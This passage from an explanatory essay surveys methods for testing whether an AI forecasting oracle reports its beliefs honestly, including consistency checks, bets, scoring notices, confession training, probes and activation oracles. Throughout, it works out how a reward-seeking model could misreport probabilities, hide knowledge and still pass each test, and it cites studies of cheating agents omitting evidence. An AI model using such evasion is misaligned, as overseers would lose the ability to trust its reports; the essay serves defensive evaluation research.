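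The model may predict text as if the date were false. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often classified those dated after 2022 as fake, even when it had classified the same text as authentic with an earlier date. Such a model might treat the 2027 log as if someone had made it up in 2022. Training on text in date order or attaching a true date and web address to every document could help. Those labels would serve some of the same purpose as a contextualised statement, though the model would still be predicting text rather than judging whether it was true.

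The model may also notice that it is reading a prompt and predict how a person would continue it. If it recognises its own writing, it may predict its own output, and then anything it writes is a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve both problems anyway, because a model with either one would not be very useful.

They worry most about a model that predicts the output of other AI systems. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, a model asked for a text too good for people to have written is more likely to predict what an AI would write. One GPT-3.5 model ended an article about the future of AI with a statement that an AI had written it.

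Suppose engineers ask the model for a paper, dated next year, that completely solves the problem of making AI safe. The model might assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people writing one, and 2 in 10,000 to a deceptive AI publishing something that looks like one. If such a paper exists, the deceptive AI is then twice as likely as people to have written it. The model may therefore write what the deceptive AI would write, even though its prediction is honest. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, unless someone finds a way around this, the method is safe only if dangerous AI was already unlikely.

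The Scientist AI would give separate probabilities that such a paper will appear and that its argument is correct. This separation is a clear advantage if the factual form keeps its meaning. It matters much less for the river gauge, because the next reading comes from an instrument and has no author for the model to imitate.

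## Testing whether the reports are honest

However engineers train the oracle, they can't see its beliefs. They can check its record of predictions, but a good record doesn't prove that its reports are honest.

If 40 out of 100 days have a 60% chance of rain and the other 60 have a 10% chance, the gauge will register rain on about 30 of the 100 days. An oracle that reports 30% every evening and one that reports 60% and 10% on the right evenings are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has a score of 0.15.

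The first oracle's record would be the same whether it can't tell the two kinds of day apart or knows which is which and withholds it. If a rival forecaster scores 0.15 using the same instruments, engineers learn that the information was available, but not whether the oracle had found it.

A test of honesty therefore needs a second source of evidence about what the oracle believes. The easiest source to get is more answers from the same oracle. The others are the oracle's account of what it did and the activity inside its network.

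### Answers that ought to agree

If an oracle gives a 60% chance that the gauge will register rain and, in a separate session, a 50% chance that it will stay dry, the reports can't both match one belief. Anyone who bet against both outcomes at those odds would profit whether or not it rained.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns ten rules of this kind into tests. One checks that the chances of an event and its negation add up to 100%. Another checks that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. A set of forecasts fails if the mismatch is at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation test 58% of the time and the conditional test 41% of the time.

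These tests don't require knowing the outcomes, so engineers can apply them today to forecasts about 2028. Some also predict accuracy fairly well. Across the forecasters in the study, failures on the conditional test correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on the website questions and at 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. The negation test was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

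Newer models do better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on a harder rule. Suppose an oracle believes that a storm has a 50% chance of arriving tonight, and that the chance of a flood is 80% if the storm arrives and 10% if it doesn't. Its overall probability of a flood must be 45%. Potash asked for each such probability in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

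The weaker models had larger gaps between their answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

A forecaster can be coherent without being honest. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning from 15 models' forecasts of share prices. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, although the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. They point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent, and that coherent answers may not match what a model believes.

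A reward-seeker could pass a consistency check by lying. Suppose the oracle halves every probability of a flood, reporting 22.5% overall, 40% if the storm arrives and 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent with each other, but the oracle would also have to adjust its answers to other questions. If asked how likely it is that the storm came given that the river stayed below the mark, it would have to say 39% to match its other answers, when the honest answer is 18%. Asking more questions makes lying harder, especially when the oracle can't see its earlier answers, but a capable model can calculate what it needs to say. An oracle could also answer 50% to everything, which passes several of the tests that Paleka and colleagues used.

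### Forecasts and their revisions

A forecast should also agree with its own later versions. As in recursive forecasting, any rise that the oracle can foresee on Monday should already be in Monday's number. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by fitting a line across many questions:

revision = β₁ × first forecast + β₀ + error.

The slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so the model is entrenching its first opinion. A negative slope means it overreacts to news. The researchers had a second language model read each chain of reasoning and estimate the belief expressed at its start and at its end. They found entrenchment across many models, prompts and kinds of question, and it was associated with less accurate forecasts.

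Noise can distort this test because a random error in the first forecast enters the revision with the opposite sign, which pushes the slope down. If an oracle's Monday beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and its reports add noise of 10 points, a perfectly rational oracle will show a slope of −0.2. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that the original method doesn't correct for this. Engineers can reduce the problem by asking several times on Monday and averaging the answers.

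An oracle that reports 30% all week passes the test trivially, because it never revises its forecast. An oracle that halves all its probabilities also passes, until the final outcome shows that its last forecasts were too low.

### Decisions and bets

The oracle's recommendations may reveal information it left out of its reports. Suppose the oracle that always says 30% also advises a farmer, in separate sessions, on whether to cut hay. If it says "wait" on exactly the 40 days with a 60% chance of rain, it can tell the two kinds of day apart and withheld this information from its reports.

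Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a general test on this idea in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate session, the model chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows, knowing its choice should not improve a prediction of whether the patient had the condition. They also checked whether the choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Neither test requires assumptions about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

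The choices added information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Knowing them reduced the squared error of the prediction by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout and by 5 to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Some of this improvement may reflect noise in the reports rather than withheld information. A report and a choice from separate sessions are two imperfect readings of the same belief, so together they predict better than either alone. Averaging several reports before the comparison would help separate the two explanations.

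The paper also proves a limit on tests of this kind. If a model passes both tests, its reports, choices and outcomes could all have come from a nearly rational decision-maker that believed its own reports. No further test on the same data can do better without assuming something about the model's preferences. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

Bets can measure a belief more precisely, and Smolin and Wilder offered them at odds of up to 19 to 1. An oracle that reports a 3% chance of a flood but bets on one at 9 to 1 is acting as if the chance were at least 10%. In their experiment, the strongest model came close to switching its choice at the right probabilities, so a large gap between a strong model's reports and its bets would deserve investigation.

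Stakes are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether other models would solve arithmetic and logic problems, and bet invented money on their predictions at even odds. The models were right on 74% of bets of up to 1,000 coins and on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more. Stakes therefore ranked the models' confidence well, but they don't translate into probabilities, because any prediction with more than an even chance of being right is worth a bet at even odds. Models that bet were right 81.5% of the time, against 79.1% for models that didn't, a small gain that could be due to chance.

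A reward-seeker can hide a risk only if it also skews its bets and advice to match its reports. This is easy if it recognises that all three are part of the same test.

### With and without signs of grading

Engineers can also test honesty by changing whether the oracle expects a score. Højmark and colleagues did this thoroughly by training copies of a model on invented documents about the grader. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes less work.

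Yamin and colleagues asked their medical questions again with a note that the squared error would determine the model's score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the reports changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed considerably more. The result for the first two models is mildly reassuring, but a neatly posed question about a patient's diagnosis may look like a test even without the note.

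The wording of the notice can also affect the answer. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) ran a probability task under three sets of rules: without scoring, with scoring, and with scoring followed by the true answer. The researchers removed a sentence warning that hedging towards 0.5 loses points, because in one pilot session it had moved the answer from 0.5 to 1.0. A model might change its answer to earn points, or because it took the warning as advice. A good notice should therefore say only that a program will score the answer, without hinting at which answers score well.

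A reward-seeker passes this test if it assumes someone is always scoring, or doesn't believe a notice that nobody is. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen models answered prompts from an honesty test, and in about 97% of the answers a judge found no sign that the models knew they were being tested. The models may not have noticed, or may have noticed without mentioning it.

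### Training a model to admit its faults

Another approach is to ask the model what it did wrong and train it to answer honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version, tried on GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model is prompted for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model can gain reward by admitting that it cheated but can't lose any.

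In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the model may have hidden a larger share of its misbehaviour. It would have hidden about 9% if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

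OpenAI got a more encouraging result when it used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that backing up the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that satisfies the judge.

That explanation works best when a fault leaves evidence that a judge can check. For example, a judge can count the words in a sentence or see that a program's tests have changed. But if an oracle believes an event is 60% likely and reports 30%, the judge has no such evidence, and a plausible confession takes no more effort than a true one. A reward-seeker would admit only the faults the judge could detect, much as an evaluation simulator would.

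Models without this training also leave things out of their reports, which is another reason for caution. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied 44 versions of AI models on tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions. By its corrected estimates, about 83% of the final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent had not cheated, and about 51% when it had. So a cheating agent's report often still contains the evidence, but agents omit it more often when they have cheated, which is when it matters most.

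Training an oracle to confess could also alter its forecasts, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers switch off while the main model answers, so the forecasts don't change. It is still hard for the judge to tell which confessions about a hidden belief are true.

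### Probes, and what they find

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. To build one, engineers give the network statements they know to be true or false, record the activity each statement produces, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They then apply the probe to other statements, hoping to learn which ones the network represents as true.

The main objection is that the labels come from people. Yamin and colleagues point out that these labels add outside information, which makes it hard to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief. Like the reporter in the diamond vault, the probe may fit every label by learning what people would call true.

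Engineers can train the probe on a rain gauge's readings instead of human labels. But the network's activity contains the evening's pressure and humidity in some form, so the probe may learn to forecast rain from them itself. It would then separate the 60% days from the 10% days even if the oracle had never done so.

Engineers can check for this by training an identical classifier on the raw weather record. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe has shown nothing about the oracle. If the probe does much better, the network has probably computed something useful that its reports leave out. Engineers can test whether the network uses this information by altering the pattern and seeing whether the advice about hay changes.

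### Models built to keep secrets

Probes and similar tools need testing on models whose secrets are already known. Johnston and colleagues used "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used models trained to keep secrets. Some gave hints about a word but never said it. Others acted as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it, and others followed coded instructions without revealing them.

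An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity, so it is a different thing from an oracle that predicts rain. It works like this:

1. Engineers run the suspect model on a prompt and record its activity, which is a long list of numbers at each word.
2. They scale these lists and add them to the activity of a second model, at places in its prompt marked by filler symbols.
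3. They ask the second model a question in ordinary English, such as what the secret word is.

The second model starts as a copy of the original model, before anyone taught it a secret. It then trains on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions the original model received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the recorded activity.

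On the hidden-word task, activation oracles found the secret 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internal activity. On coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three tasks, the oracles also matched or beat the best methods that use only a model's answers. In the strongest of those methods, the researchers simply had the model continue a message that began "The secret is". Simple prompting methods like this are therefore worth trying before examining a model's internal activity.

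Activation oracles also guess. Karvonen and colleagues found that they often give wrong answers without expressing uncertainty, because nobody trained them to express it. One of their training tasks is to judge whether a statement is true, so their training also relies on people's labels.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activity and then answer as any reader of that text could, a problem similar to the one with probes. An activation oracle applied to the rain oracle might recover the evening's weather record and make its own forecast. The paper improves the training with better conversations and activity from several layers of the network, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task.

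A reward-seeker can't easily choose its internal activity the way it chooses its words. But training it against a probe would reward any change that made the probe's reading look right, including one that only moved the information somewhere else.

### A protocol for the rain-gauge oracle

Before testing the oracle, engineers should find out which kinds of lies their tests can detect. They could train 20 copies of the oracle to lie in known ways and run the tests on them. Some copies might always report 30%, some might halve the chance of rain, and others might lie only when no notice mentions scoring. Højmark and colleagues similarly tested their method on models trained to please a known party.

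The engineers should also put an automatic recorder on the gauge over the hill and keep its readings away from the training program. They should then freeze the oracle's weights and run the tests in this order, starting with those that take the least effort and those that later tests depend on.

| Test | If the oracle fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score its reports on the station's gauge and compare them with a simple statistical forecast from the same record | It is inaccurate, ignorant or withholding, and the later tests may tell which | It gives good reports when it expects a score |
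| 2. Ask each question ten times in varied wording, along with its negation and related conditional questions | If the answers only scatter, average them. If a mismatch persists, no single belief explains the reports | One set of probabilities could lie behind the answers, though it may be a false one |
| 3. In separate sessions, ask for advice about hay and offer bets | If the choices predict rain better than the averaged reports do, it probably knows more than it reports | Its choices reveal nothing extra, which is also true of a careful liar |
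| 4. Ask about the hill gauge with a scoring notice, with a notice that no reward will follow, and with an irrelevant notice | If reports get worse only when it expects no reward, it is probably seeking reward | It ignores the notices, or doesn't believe them |
| 5. Ask it to list faults in its reports | An admission is a lead to check against the other tests | Very little |
| 6. Train a probe on the station gauge's readings and an identical classifier on the raw record | If the probe finds much more than the reports and the classifier do, the network holds information that it doesn't report | This probe found nothing hidden, but another might |

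The fourth test deserves the most effort because it directly measures the difference between an honest oracle and a reward-seeker. The notice that no reward will follow is true, since the weights are frozen. Engineers can compare the reports the same evening, but they need the recorder's data to tell which were better. Suppose the hill gauge follows the 100-day pattern, and the oracle reports 60% and 10% when it expects a score but 30% when it doesn't. The average difference in Brier score is 0.06, and an average result would reach two standard errors after about 50 evenings, so engineers who wanted a reliable answer would plan for at least 100.

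Engineers should keep some of the tests out of both training and selection, because an oracle that fails a test may learn to pass it without becoming more honest. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one consistency rule, the forecasts became more consistent with that rule but didn't reliably become more consistent with other rules or more accurate. Trying many versions of the oracle and keeping the one that passes has the same weakness.

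The planted liars let engineers estimate roughly how much passing the tests should lower their suspicion of the oracle. Suppose the tests catch 18 of the 20 liars and wrongly accuse one honest copy in 20. If engineers had put the chance that their oracle was dishonest at 10%, a clean result would lower it to about 1%. This calculation assumes that a dishonest oracle would lie in the same ways as the planted copies, so it is of little use for an oracle that recognises the tests, or one that is honest about rain every evening and would lie only about a flood.
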